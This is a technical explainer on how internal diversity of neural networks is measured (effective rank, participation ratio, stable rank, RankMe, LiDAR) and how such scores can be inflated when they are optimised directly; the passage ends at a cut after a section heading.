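# Metrics for the internal diversity of neural networks and how easily they are inflated

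## What internal diversity is and why anyone would measure it

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list is the output, such as a probability for every possible class of image or every possible next word. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the task loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks can have the same loss even if their intermediate layers compute quite different things. They may differ, for example, in internal diversity, which is the degree to which the parts of a system differ from one another by some stated measure. The parts may be directions of activity within a layer, whole networks in a group, or sub-networks inside one layer.

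Two networks can produce the same outputs with very different internal activity. Consider a network with two layers that only multiply, the first by a matrix W₁ and the second by W₂. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged because the two changes cancel, but it can stretch, squash or mix the activity between the layers in almost any way. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that networks performing the same task can therefore differ widely in which inputs they represent as similar, and that only those performing it with the smallest possible weights are guaranteed to agree.

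*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture is a complete record of the network's outputs, and the activity of each hidden unit can also be shown as a picture. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder and the other from ordinary gradient training. The skulls match, but the hidden pictures look radically different. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains that if two networks respond differently to the same inputs, their activity must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, don't imply that the activity in earlier layers is similar.

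### Why people want variety inside

One reason to measure internal diversity is that it can help a network transfer to new tasks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes how training tends to stop at the smallest set of features that solves the task, where a feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses. A common example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them. Once the network confidently classifies a photograph correctly, the gradient from that photograph is close to zero, so it barely pushes the weights towards learning the animal's shape as well. A network that had learned both features would score no better on those photographs, but it could use the shape to recognise a cow on a beach.

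People also measure diversity because it can reduce the errors of an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, called its members, usually by averaging or voting. Suppose three members each classify the same ten photographs and each gets one wrong. If they all fail on the same photograph, the majority vote fails there too, and the ensemble is 90% accurate, like each member. If they fail on different photographs, the two correct members outvote the wrong one each time, and the ensemble is 100% accurate.

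For averages there is a formula. Let P members have errors of equal variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has variance

σ² × ((1 − ρ)/P + ρ).

With five members and no correlation, the variance drops to a fifth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5 it drops only to 0.6σ², and with a correlation of 1 it does not drop at all. The formula comes from portfolio theory, where the members are investments. *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (Chakrabarti and Balachundhar, 2025) applies it to parallel streams inside a language model. The formula holds σ² fixed, so it leaves out the harm done by a method that makes members differ by making each of them worse. Such a method can easily lose more than it gains.

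People also want variety because it helps them estimate uncertainty. Suppose three members of an ensemble give one image probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of showing a tumour, and all three give another image 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both images, but the members have learned rules that conflict on the first, and their disagreement is a warning. A single network could not give that warning, and neither could three copies of it, because copies always agree.

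Some internal diversity is undesirable, though. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training leaves networks with "fractured" representations, in which disconnected parts each implement the same idea, such as how to add, for a different context. Such a network has many differing parts, but they suspect that this fracturing harms generalisation and later learning, because improving one copy doesn't improve the others.

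Still, if variety is useful and the task loss does not reward it, the obvious proposal is to measure it and train for it directly. The new training objective is then

total loss = task loss + γ × (similarity between the parts),

where the coefficient γ sets how much task performance one is prepared to pay for difference. Yunis uses an objective of this kind, training networks one after another and penalising each for its resemblance to an earlier one. Everything then depends on the number that goes in the brackets.

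### What there is to measure

The basic object is a layer's representation, the matrix of its activations over a set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. The example below has four inputs and two units.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

The covariance matrix of a representation records how much each unit varies across inputs and how much each pair of units varies together. In this example, each unit has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 3. Because the units tend to rise and fall together, most of the variance, 8, lies along the direction in which both rise at once. The remaining 2 lies along the direction in which one rises while the other falls. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and together they make up the spectrum of the representation. The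 spectrum would be 10 and 0 if the units were exact copies of each other, and 5 and 5 if they were uncorrelated.

A mixture-of-experts layer has to be measured differently. It consists of several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides which of them process each token (a word or piece of a word). With four experts, the router might give the token "whale" weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 and send it only to the two experts with the highest weights. One can then count what share of the tokens in a long text each expert received.

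### Entropy as an effective number

Both the spectrum and the router's counts can be written as shares that add up to 1, and in both cases we want to know how many of the shares are large enough to matter. Ecologists have the same problem with species. Leinster (2020) points out in *Entropy and Diversity* that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human, so for many purposes there is barely more than one species.

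Leinster builds the measure from the idea of rarity. If a type has share p, its rarity is 1/p. The diversity of the whole is the average rarity, taken as a geometric mean in which each type counts in proportion to its share:

D = (1/p₁)^p₁ × (1/p₂)^p₂ × … × (1/pₙ)^pₙ.

D equals e^H, where H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) is the Shannon entropy of the shares. With four equal shares, every type has a rarity of 4, so D is 4. With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, H is about 0.17 and D is about 1.2. D always lies between 1 and the number of types, and it equals the number of types only when all the shares are equal, hence the name "effective number". The spectrum of 8 and 2 above gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and an effective number of about 1.65.

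The exponential of entropy, called the effective number, reflects the loss of species better than entropy itself does. Leinster shows this with an example adapted from the ecologist Lou Jost. If a plague wipes out 90% of a million equally common species, entropy falls by about 17%. If a community of four equally common species loses one, entropy falls by about 21%, even though a smaller share of the species is lost. The effective number falls by 90% in the first case and 25% in the second.

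The exponential of entropy is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. For the shares 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, counting the types gives 4, the exponential of entropy gives about 1.18, and the inverse of the sum of squared shares gives about 1.06. Leinster regards none of these measures as the right one, so a reported number of directions used by a layer means little without the formula used to compute it.

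Two properties of effective numbers matter for neural networks. They depend only on each type's share of the total, so multiplying every activation in a layer by ten doesn't change them. They also don't account for how similar the types are. A forest of ten equally common species scores 10 whether the species are all larches or very different trees. Leinster calls this a glaring deficiency.

### Four metrics, and the thing they stand in for

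Research on neural networks mostly uses four kinds of metric for internal diversity. Effective rank is an effective number computed from the spectrum of a representation, and people interpret it as the number of directions the representation uses. Similarity indices, the best known being centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare how two representations arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and low similarity counts as diversity. Ensemble disagreement is the share of inputs on which members predict different classes, or the spread of their outputs around the average. Routing entropy measures how evenly a router spreads its tokens, or its weights for a single token, over the experts.

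People want networks to have functional diversity, which means differences between parts that change what the network can do on a specified set of tasks. The set is specified because a difference that has no effect on one set of tasks may matter on another. Each metric is a proxy for functional diversity. Inflation is a rise in a diversity score without a rise in functional diversity.

A layer can get a high diversity score even when its experts are identical. If it has four identical experts and the router divides the tokens equally among them, the effective number of experts is 4, yet any one of them could replace all four without changing the output. Ecologists require that merging two identical species leave a diversity score unchanged, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this among the requirements for a diversity measure. Entropy over labels doesn't meet this requirement,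 because merging the four experts lowers the score from 4 to 1.

Yunis describes a subtler case than exact copies, which can arise when one requires two vectors inside a network to be orthogonal (at right angles). Suppose one vector is a 10 followed by a hundred 1s, and the other is a 10 followed by a hundred −1s. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 100 − 100 = 0, so the vectors are orthogonal, even though the same entry is by far the largest in both. Yunis thinks such a pair would likely carry the same content.

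How much inflation matters depends on how researchers use the score. They may train networks in the usual way, compute the score afterwards, and check whether the networks that score high also do better on new tasks. In that case the score has no influence on the weights, so training does not specifically favour inflation. But if the score is part of the training objective, the optimiser adjusts perhaps billions of weights in whatever way raises it most easily, and the objective rewards inflation as much as functional diversity.

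The general warning here is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

A strong correlation among networks not trained for diversity is only weak evidence that it will hold in networks trained for it. Strong optimisation can produce networks unlike any in which the correlation held, and *Embedded Agency* adds that weak optimisation may not reveal the problem in advance.

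Despite Goodhart's law, optimizing an imperfect diversity metric can still increase diversity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes a proxy as M = G + ξ, the goal plus a discrepancy, and examines what happens to G as M becomes very large. Here G would be functional diversity, M the score, and ξ everything else that affects the score. In the benign case, the score stops being informative about the goal, but the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum. The outcome depends largely on how readily ξ takes extreme values. When the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the result is benign. When extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, a very high score is mostly discrepancy. For a diversity metric, the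 important question is therefore how easily training can increase ξ, which depends on the metric's formula.

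## Effective rank: the formula and how unused directions raise it

Ordinary rank counts the independent directions that a matrix's rows span. It is not very informative about a neural network's activations, because a direction with a billionth of the variance counts as much as the strongest one. Roy and Vetterli (2007) introduced effective rank, a smooth version of this count, in *The Effective Rank* to solve a related problem in signal processing. They wanted to tune a set of parameters until a matrix lost rank, but gradient methods can't minimise a quantity that changes only in whole steps. They therefore meant effective rank to be optimised from the start, though they wanted to lower it.

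Their definition applies to any matrix that isn't all zeros. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and those amounts are its singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_Q. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives the shares p_k = σ_k / (σ₁ + … + σ_Q).
2. Compute the Shannon entropy H of the shares.
3. Take e^H.

Effective rank is the ecologists' effective number with singular values in place of species. The earlier table of four inputs and two units has singular values of about 5.66 and 2.83. Their shares are 2/3 and 1/3, so H is about 0.64 and the effective rank is about 1.89.

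Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, and that the two are equal only when all the non-zero singular values are the same. Rotating the activations doesn't change the effective rank. One of their examples is a four-by-four matrix with a correlation parameter ρ. Its ordinary rank is 4 whenever 0 ≤ ρ < 1, but its effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

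### Two versions under one name

The same four inputs had an effective number of 1.65 earlier because that calculation used the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, 8 and 2, instead of the singular values of the activations. Once each unit's mean is subtracted, the eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by the number of inputs. Squaring makes the values more unequal, turning a ratio of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. The eigenvalue version therefore gives a lower number, unless all the non-zero values are equal, in which case the two versions agree.

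Both versions follow from Roy and Vetterli's definition, applied either to the activations or to their covariance matrix, and recent papers use both. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) and *RankUp* (2026) use the singular values of the activations. *RankUp* designs recommender systems for advertising and treats a higher effective rank as a goal. *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) and *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix.

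There is some reason to prefer eigenvalues. Roy and Vetterli justify the phrase "effective dimension" with a theorem that L. L. Campbell published in 1960. The theorem concerns R independent random vectors with M components each, and the products formed by multiplying one component from each vector. Describing all these products takes M^R coefficients, but roughly (effective rank)^R of them are enough to make the error vanish as R grows, so each vector has, on average, as many significant dimensions as its effective rank. The shares in this theorem are shares of variance, and for a layer's activations the variances are the eigenvalues.

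Effective rank also depends on whether the activations are centred. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the diversity of language models' outputs, points out that the average direction dominates the spectrum unless one subtracts the mean. A layer whose activations all share a large constant offset would look almost one-dimensional, even if they varied around it in many directions.

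### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio is another count of directions in use. It starts from the eigenvalues and needs no logarithms:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

Eigenvalues of 8 and 2 give 100/68, or about 1.47. According to *Differential Functionalism* (2026), physicists use the reciprocal of this ratio to tell a quantum state that spreads over a whole system from one that sits on a few sites. The same work calls the participation ratio itself "effective rank", and describes it as the ordinary rank with a penalty for unevenness. If r eigenvalues are non-zero, with mean μ and variance s², then

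PR = r / (1 + s²/μ²).

*BenchScope* (2026) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues. The participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so small ones barely affect it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, attribute the participation ratio's popularity to this property, since one tiny extra eigenvalue raises the ordinary rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. Suppose a layer has five directions of variance 1 and gains a sixth of variance 0.01. The participation ratio rises from 5 to 5.02, the effective rank from eigenvalues to 5.06, and the effective rank from singular values to 5.34.

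Stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, so eigenvalues of 8 and 2 give 1.25. It takes little compute, as the blog post *Matrix Effective Rank* explains. The sum comes directly from the squared entries of the matrix, and only the largest singular value is needed, whereas the entropy formula needs all the singular values. Stable rank is also the most conservative of these measures. For any spectrum, it is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank from eigenvalues, which is at most the effective rank from singular values.

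### A hundred dimensions, five of them in use

Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, and its activations have variance 1 in each of five directions and none elsewhere. Each of the five has a 0.2 share of the variance, and every formula gives an effective rank of 5. If the next layer has zero weight on the other 95 directions, adding independent noise of variance 0.05 to each of them doesn't change the network's output for any input.

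The total variance is now 5 + 95 × 0.05 = 9.75. Each direction in use has a share of 1/9.75, or about 0.103, and each noise direction has 0.05/9.75, or about 0.005. The entropy is

H = 5 × (1/9.75) × ln 9.75 + 95 × (0.05/9.75) × ln 195 ≈ 1.168 + 2.569 = 3.737,

and e^3.737 is about 42.

The singular-value version uses the square roots of the variances, which are 1 and about 0.224. Over all 100 directions these add up to about 26.24, so each direction in use has a share of about 0.038 and each noise direction has about 0.0085. The entropy is about 0.623 + 3.857 = 4.480, which makes the effective rank about 88. This score is much higher because a noise direction has a twentieth of the variance of a direction in use but more than a fifth of its singular value. The participation ratio, which uses the variances, is 9.75² / (5 + 95 × 0.05²), or about 18.

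| Noise variance in each of the 95 directions | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank (eigenvalues) | Effective rank (singular values) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 12.4 | 65.5 |
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 18.2 | 42.0 | 88.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The score rises sharply even when noise makes up much less of the variance than in the main example, where it is almost half. With a noise variance of 0.01, noise is only 16% of the total, and the singular-value version still rises from 5 to about 65. *RankUp* recommends effective rank as robust because ordinary rank is so sensitive to infinitesimal noise. That is fair for infinitesimal noise, but small noise in many directions can still raise effective rank a lot, because the contributions add up and a wide layer has many directions. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, use a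 similar construction to criticise scores that use only the covariance spectrum. They append independent noise to a representation, which shouldn't make it any more useful.

Chun and colleagues remove some of this noise by running the same inputs through the system twice and multiplying activations from the first run by activations from the second. Noise that changes between runs then averages out of the participation ratio. The correction wouldn't help if the 95 extra directions carried a fixed but irrelevant function of the input, such as a scrambled code for its pixels, because that would be identical in both runs.

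They also show that the score depends on how many inputs one measures. With P inputs, Q units and a true participation ratio of γ, the measured ratio follows roughly

1/PR ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ,

provided that all three numbers are large and that activity is fairly uniform across inputs and units. If the true value is 100 and the layer has 1,000 units, 200 inputs give about 63 and 2,000 inputs give about 87. The network is the same in both cases, so comparing scores from samples of different sizes can produce a difference in "diversity" from nothing.

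### Why training for effective rank feeds weak directions

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, work out what happens to the effective rank when one direction gains a little variance. Let T be the total variance. Extra variance in direction k raises its share p_k and dilutes all the others. The entropy then changes at the rate (ln(1/p_k) − H)/T, and since effective rank is e^H, its own rate of change is

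(effective rank / T) × (ln(1/p_k) − H).

This is positive when ln(1/p_k) is greater than H, or equivalently when p_k is less than 1 divided by the effective rank. The effective rank is the average rarity of the directions, so adding to a direction that is rarer than average raises it, and adding to a more common one lowers it.

In the noisy 100-dimensional layer, the threshold is 1/42, or about 0.024. The noise directions, with shares of 0.005, are well below it, so an extra 0.01 of variance in any one of them raises the effective rank by about 0.066. The five directions in use are above the threshold, so the same increase in one of them lowers the effective rank by about 0.063. The score therefore falls when the network strengthens the only directions that affect its output. The noise directions stay below the threshold until they are as strong as the five in use, at which point the effective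 rank is 100.

The effect is strongest for empty directions because ln(1/p_k) grows without limit as p_k approaches zero. Bathula and Joshi prove that adding a small enough amount of variance to previously unused directions always raises the effective rank, even if it also disturbs the old directions. The participation ratio follows the same threshold rule, with its own value in place of the effective rank, but its slope at zero is finite. In the noise-free example, that slope is 2 per unit of variance added to an empty direction.

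Suppose that training minimises the task loss minus γ times the effective rank. If the next layer ignores a direction, changing the activity there doesn't change the output, so the task loss provides no gradient against it. The diversity term then increases the variance in that direction for as long as its share is below the threshold, although weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would limit the increase somewhat. In a direction that the next layer uses, extra variance changes the outputs and usually raises the task loss. The easiest way to increase the score is therefore to increase activity in directions that the next layer ignores.

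The formula contains only variances, so what that activity represents doesn't affect the score. A new feature that would help on later tasks raises the score exactly as much as a random mixture of pixels with the same variance. The network may still learn the useful feature, but the diversity term doesn't push it toward that feature over the random mixture, which is much easier to produce.

The choice between eigenvalues and singular values also affects how training starts. Weights control the amplitude of activity, and variance is the square of amplitude. When effective rank is computed from eigenvalues, its gradient with respect to amplitude vanishes as the amplitude approaches zero, so a direction with no activity can stay inactive, although a weakly active one grows. When it is computed from singular values, the gradient gets stronger as the amplitude shrinks.

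### An experiment with memorised labels

Bathula and Joshi derived their rule to explain an experiment on wrong labels. They trained image classifiers on 20,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing a fraction of the labels with random wrong ones. Networks trained on such data tend to first learn patterns that many pictures share and later memorise the wrong labels. Every five passes through the data, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights for each picture in a fixed sample, and calculated the effective rank of these gradients from eigenvalues.

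The effective rank rose while the network was memorising and fell once it had fitted the wrong labels. The peak was higher when more labels were wrong. In ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network, it averaged 28.9 with clean labels, 62.7 with 20% of labels wrong and 97.1 with 60% wrong.

To find which pictures were responsible, they removed one picture at a time at the peak and recomputed the score. With half the labels wrong, wrongly labelled pictures made up 95% of the hundred largest contributors in ResNet18 and 69% in a vision transformer. Memorised wrong labels contributed 0.075 each, while correctly labelled pictures with unusually high loss contributed slightly less than zero on average, which suggests that the method doesn't simply find difficult pictures. The pattern also held for real human labelling mistakes, which made up 40% of one sample and 94% of its hundred largest contributors.

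Most of these results fit the derivative rule. In a small convolutional network, the wrong labels added no new directions and raised effective rank only by strengthening weak ones. In ResNet18 on the harder CIFAR-100, 59% of the variance from wrongly labelled pictures lay outside the directions spanned by the clean pictures. The vision transformer fits less well, because the first-order formula predicted a slightly smaller contribution from wrong labels than from clean ones, but the actual contribution was larger.

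However, these results concern the spectrum of gradients, not activations. A picture's gradient in the last layer combines its activations with the error in the predicted probabilities. Changing the label changes the error, and therefore the gradient, even if every activation stays the same. The experiment is good evidence that fitting useless information can spread out a spectrum and raise its effective rank, but it doesn't establish whether a layer's activations spread out in the same way during memorisation.

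### Rescaling, and networks that have learned nothing

Effective rank can also rise without any noise, because one layer can rescale its activity and the next can undo the change, as in the earlier example of two layers that only multiply. Thilak and colleagues observe that a linear map can change the covariance spectrum arbitrarily. In the four-input example, the variances are 8 and 2, and the effective rank is 1.65. Halving the activity along the stronger direction makes both variances 2 and raises the effective rank to 2. Shrinking the activity along the weaker direction tenfold instead gives variances of 8 and 0.02, and an effective rank of about 1.02. Both maps are invertible, so all three representations contain the same information. A linear classifier trained on the frozen representation (a linear probe) could do equally well on each of them if nothing penalised large weights.

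An invertible map can't create variance where there is none, so it can't push the effective rank above the ordinary rank. If the variance is spread equally over five directions, the effective rank is already 5 and can't rise. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function between layers, which stops the next layer from undoing an arbitrary mixture of units. But because the common ReLU function keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. This rescaling generally changes the spectrum.

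Rescaling does affect a probe trained with a penalty on large weights. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) analyses this case while holding fixed both the total variance and the information about the target. Changing the spectrum from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8 raises the effective rank from 1.38 to 1.96. The probe needs large weights to use a low-variance direction, so the same rise in effective rank comes with better prediction if the target depends mainly on the weaker direction, and worse prediction if it depends mainly on the stronger one, which has lost variance.

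A network with random weights can have a very high effective rank. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to forecast time series, once from random weights and once from weights pretrained on text. The random network's effective rank, averaged over its 28 layers, fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 training steps. The pretrained network's fell from about 50 to about 27, and it learned to forecast much faster. Choosing the starting weights by effective rank would have meant picking the random ones. Roger and colleagues suggest that the random network has to compress its activity into a few usable directions before it can specialise.

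Researchers disagree about whether a higher or lower effective rank is better, perhaps because of cases like this. *Dense Feature Learning via Linear Structure Preservation in Medical Data* (2026) presents its method's effective rank of 86.4, compared with 38.2 for ordinary supervised training, as an advantage. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) interprets a high value as a sign of noisy features. Wei and colleagues score a language model by how much training lowers its effective rank, and interpret the drop as noise reduction. These interpretations may be compatible, because the variance that training removes may be mostly noise in one network and mostly useful features in another.

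### What the number does capture

Effective rank can't exceed ordinary rank, so a score of 42 guarantees that the activations vary along at least 42 independent directions. These directions are available to the next layer, whether or not it uses them.

Low scores help detect collapse. If all the activations lie exactly on one line, the effective rank is 1, and neither the next layer nor a probe can get more than one number from each input. If every input produces the same activations, the centred matrix is all zeros and the effective rank is undefined. A score of 1.02 is more ambiguous because, as the rescaling example showed, the weak direction may still carry information. A steep drop is still worth investigating. When Roger and colleagues retrained the pretrained model on time series, its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to about 25, and it got worse at predicting text.

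Between the extremes, effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Evenness has some practical value of its own, because it is easier to train a classifier by gradient descent on evenly spread inputs. Garrido and colleagues consider the entropy formula's sensitivity to evenness an advantage over a plain count of directions.

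## Whether a higher effective rank goes with better performance

The main case for effective rank as a sign of quality comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. People who train these networks need such a score because the training loss is a poor guide to how useful a network will be for later tasks, and testing it on those tasks requires labels they may not have.

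### Dimensional collapse and the penalties against it

A common self-supervised method makes two altered copies, or views, of each photograph, for instance by cropping it in different places and shifting its colours. A network called the encoder turns each view into a representation, and a smaller network called the projector turns the representation into an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of two views of the same photograph more similar. Afterwards, researchers usually discard the projector and judge the encoder's representations by the accuracy of a linear probe.

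An encoder can meet this objective by giving every photograph the same output, which makes every pair of views match perfectly but is useless. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that such an encoder reaches zero loss even if the network must also predict hidden parts of the image. Contrastive methods avoid this complete collapse by also pushing apart the embeddings of different photographs.

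But the embeddings can still occupy far fewer dimensions than are available, which is known as dimensional collapse. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) credits Hua and colleagues with first demonstrating it in 2021. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found that it also happens in contrastive methods and identified two causes. The first is strong alteration of the images. If a feature varies a lot between views of the same photograph, the easiest way to make the views match is to drop that feature. The second is that gradient training itself tends to produce low-rank solutions.

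Bardes, Ponce and LeCun designed the loss in *VICReg* (2021) to prevent both kinds of collapse. It adds up three terms, each with its own weight:

1. The invariance term is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views of the same photograph.
2. The variance term is max(0, 1 − standard deviation), averaged over the units of the embedding. It penalises any unit whose standard deviation across photographs is below 1.
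3. The covariance term adds up the squared covariances between different units and divides by the number of units. It penalises units that rise and fall together.

In the earlier table of four inputs and two units, each unit has a variance of 5, so the variance term is zero. The covariance between the units is 3, so the covariance term is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. If both terms are zero, every unit varies and no two are correlated, so the embedding has full rank.

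However, a projector that gave every view fresh random numbers with variance 1 would also satisfy both terms. Thilak and colleagues point out that random embeddings can have a low penalty and a high rank but be useless for any later task. Only the invariance term penalizes them, because the random numbers for two views of one photograph don't match.

Zbontar and colleagues put agreement and decorrelation into a single matrix in *Barlow Twins* (2021). Its entry C_ij is the correlation between unit i on the first views and unit j on the second views. The loss, which *BarlowRL* (2023) sets out in full, is

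sum over i of (1 − C_ii)² + λ × sum over i ≠ j of C_ij².

A unit that is pure noise has C_ii = 0 and adds 1 to the loss, so the agreement part here penalises noise in each unit separately. VICReg computes its variance and covariance terms within one set of views at a time. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that only VICReg's invariance term compares views.

### RankMe

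If dimensional collapse is a common way for these networks to fail, effective rank should help identify the failures. Garrido and colleagues tested this in RankMe, first released in 2022. They trained 110 networks with five self-supervised methods on ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, varying the learning rate, the weight decay and the settings that most directly affect rank, such as the weights of VICReg's three terms. They then computed the effective rank of the embeddings of 25,600 photographs and compared it with the accuracy of probes on ImageNet and ten other datasets.

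Within a given method, a higher rank usually went with a more accurate probe, including on datasets that the network was not trained on. The trend was clearest for DINO, a method based on clustering. It also held for a small nonlinear classifier and for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses only distances between representations. Networks chosen by effective rank were only slightly less accurate than those chosen using labelled ImageNet images.

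Their theoretical argument starts from Cover's theorem of 1965, which implies that a linear classifier can separate its training examples in more ways if those examples span more dimensions. The theorem concerns training accuracy. More dimensions also make it easier to fit wrong labels, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee better predictions on new data.

Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. When they tested VICReg networks on photographs of car models, the best network did not have the highest rank. On ImageNet, some networks with full rank were degenerate. They also advise against comparing ranks across methods, since rank isn't the only thing that affects accuracy.

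### LiDAR, and the variation it still counts

Thilak and colleagues tried to improve on RankMe by counting only directions that tell photographs apart. Their score, LiDAR, takes many photographs and many views of each:

1. Average the embeddings of each photograph's views, and compute the covariance of these averages. This is the between-image scatter, Σ_b.
2. Compute how the views of one photograph spread around their own average, averaged over photographs, and add a small constant δ in every direction. This is the within-image scatter, Σ_w.
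3. Form the matrix Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2), which amounts to dividing the first scatter by the second.
4. Compute the effective rank of the result from its eigenvalues.

If both scatters have the same principal directions, each eigenvalue is the between-image variance in one direction divided by the sum of δ and the within-image variance in that direction.

The earlier layer, with five useful directions of variance 1 and 95 useless ones of variance 0.05, has an ordinary effective rank of about 42, calculated from eigenvalues. Suppose 90% of the variance in the useful directions lies between photographs and 10% between views of the same photograph, a ratio of 9. If the other 95 directions contain fresh noise for every view, their between-photograph variance is zero, and LiDAR is 5. Thilak and colleagues prove more generally that, for a small enough δ, appending independent noise to an embedding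 doesn't raise its LiDAR score.

Suppose instead that the 95 directions contain something fixed but irrelevant, such as a random serial number that the encoder can read from any crop of the photograph. If 90% of their variance lies between photographs, their ratio is also 9, so all 100 eigenvalues are equal and LiDAR is 100. The ordinary effective rank is still 42 because it gives weak directions less weight. LiDAR removes that difference in strength, so stable but useless variation can inflate it more than it inflates the ordinary effective rank, which LiDAR was meant to improve on.

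*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) proves that an encoder can be entirely of this kind. In its example, each input contains the text to be recovered, some random numbers shared by both views, and some noise specific to each view. The encoder outputs only the shared random numbers, so its outputs for the two views are identical. These outputs have equal variance in every direction but contain no information about the text. By the formula above, LiDAR would give this encoder the maximum score.

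The same work trained real networks to encode misspelled text. One learned to match its own encoding of the clean text, and another learned to predict the clean text's characters. Their effective ranks were nearly the same, at 15.76 and 15.82, but given a corrupted sentence and 40,000 clean candidates, the first found the right one 13.5% of the time and the second 98.8%. The two training recipes differed in several other loss terms, and each ran only once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that networks with nearly equal effective rank can differ greatly in what they retain.

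LiDAR often tracks accuracy better than RankMe does. Its clearest advantage is on I-JEPA, a method that hides parts of an image and trains an encoder to predict their representations from the visible parts. The ordinary effective rank of I-JEPA networks rises sharply early in training and then falls quickly, and accuracy peaks far from the point of highest rank. LiDAR starts low and rises with accuracy.

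Thilak and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well each score agreed with probe accuracy. Tau is the share of network pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a tau of 0.58 means that about 79% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.82 means about 91%. The table below gives the tau for each score and the ImageNet accuracy of the network it ranked highest.

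| Networks | Tau, RankMe | Tau, LiDAR | Accuracy, top by RankMe | Accuracy, top by LiDAR | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.82 | 56.8% | 67.9% | 70.6% |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.84 | 53.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
| data2vec, another masking method | 0.22 | 0.55 | 48.7% | 59.4% | 60.4% |
| SimCLR, a contrastive method | 0.50 | 0.82 | 56.5% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

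In the grid search, which varied one setting at a time, LiDAR has a large advantage over RankMe, but part of it comes from computing LiDAR on altered images and RankMe on clean ones. When Thilak and colleagues computed RankMe on altered images too, its tau rose to 0.75 and it led to the same 67.9% network. This change helped much less for data2vec, where the best network by RankMe reached only 51.5%, so LiDAR's division by within-image scatter probably matters there.

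In the random search, which varied all settings at once over 20 training runs, the gap in correlation nearly disappeared, and RankMe on altered images had the highest tau, 0.90. But the top-ranked networks still differed a lot in accuracy. Tau counts all pairs equally, and many pairs match a clearly bad network with a clearly good one. A score can order those pairs correctly and still fail to identify the best of the good networks, which is what matters when choosing one.

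### When the spectrum is itself a training target

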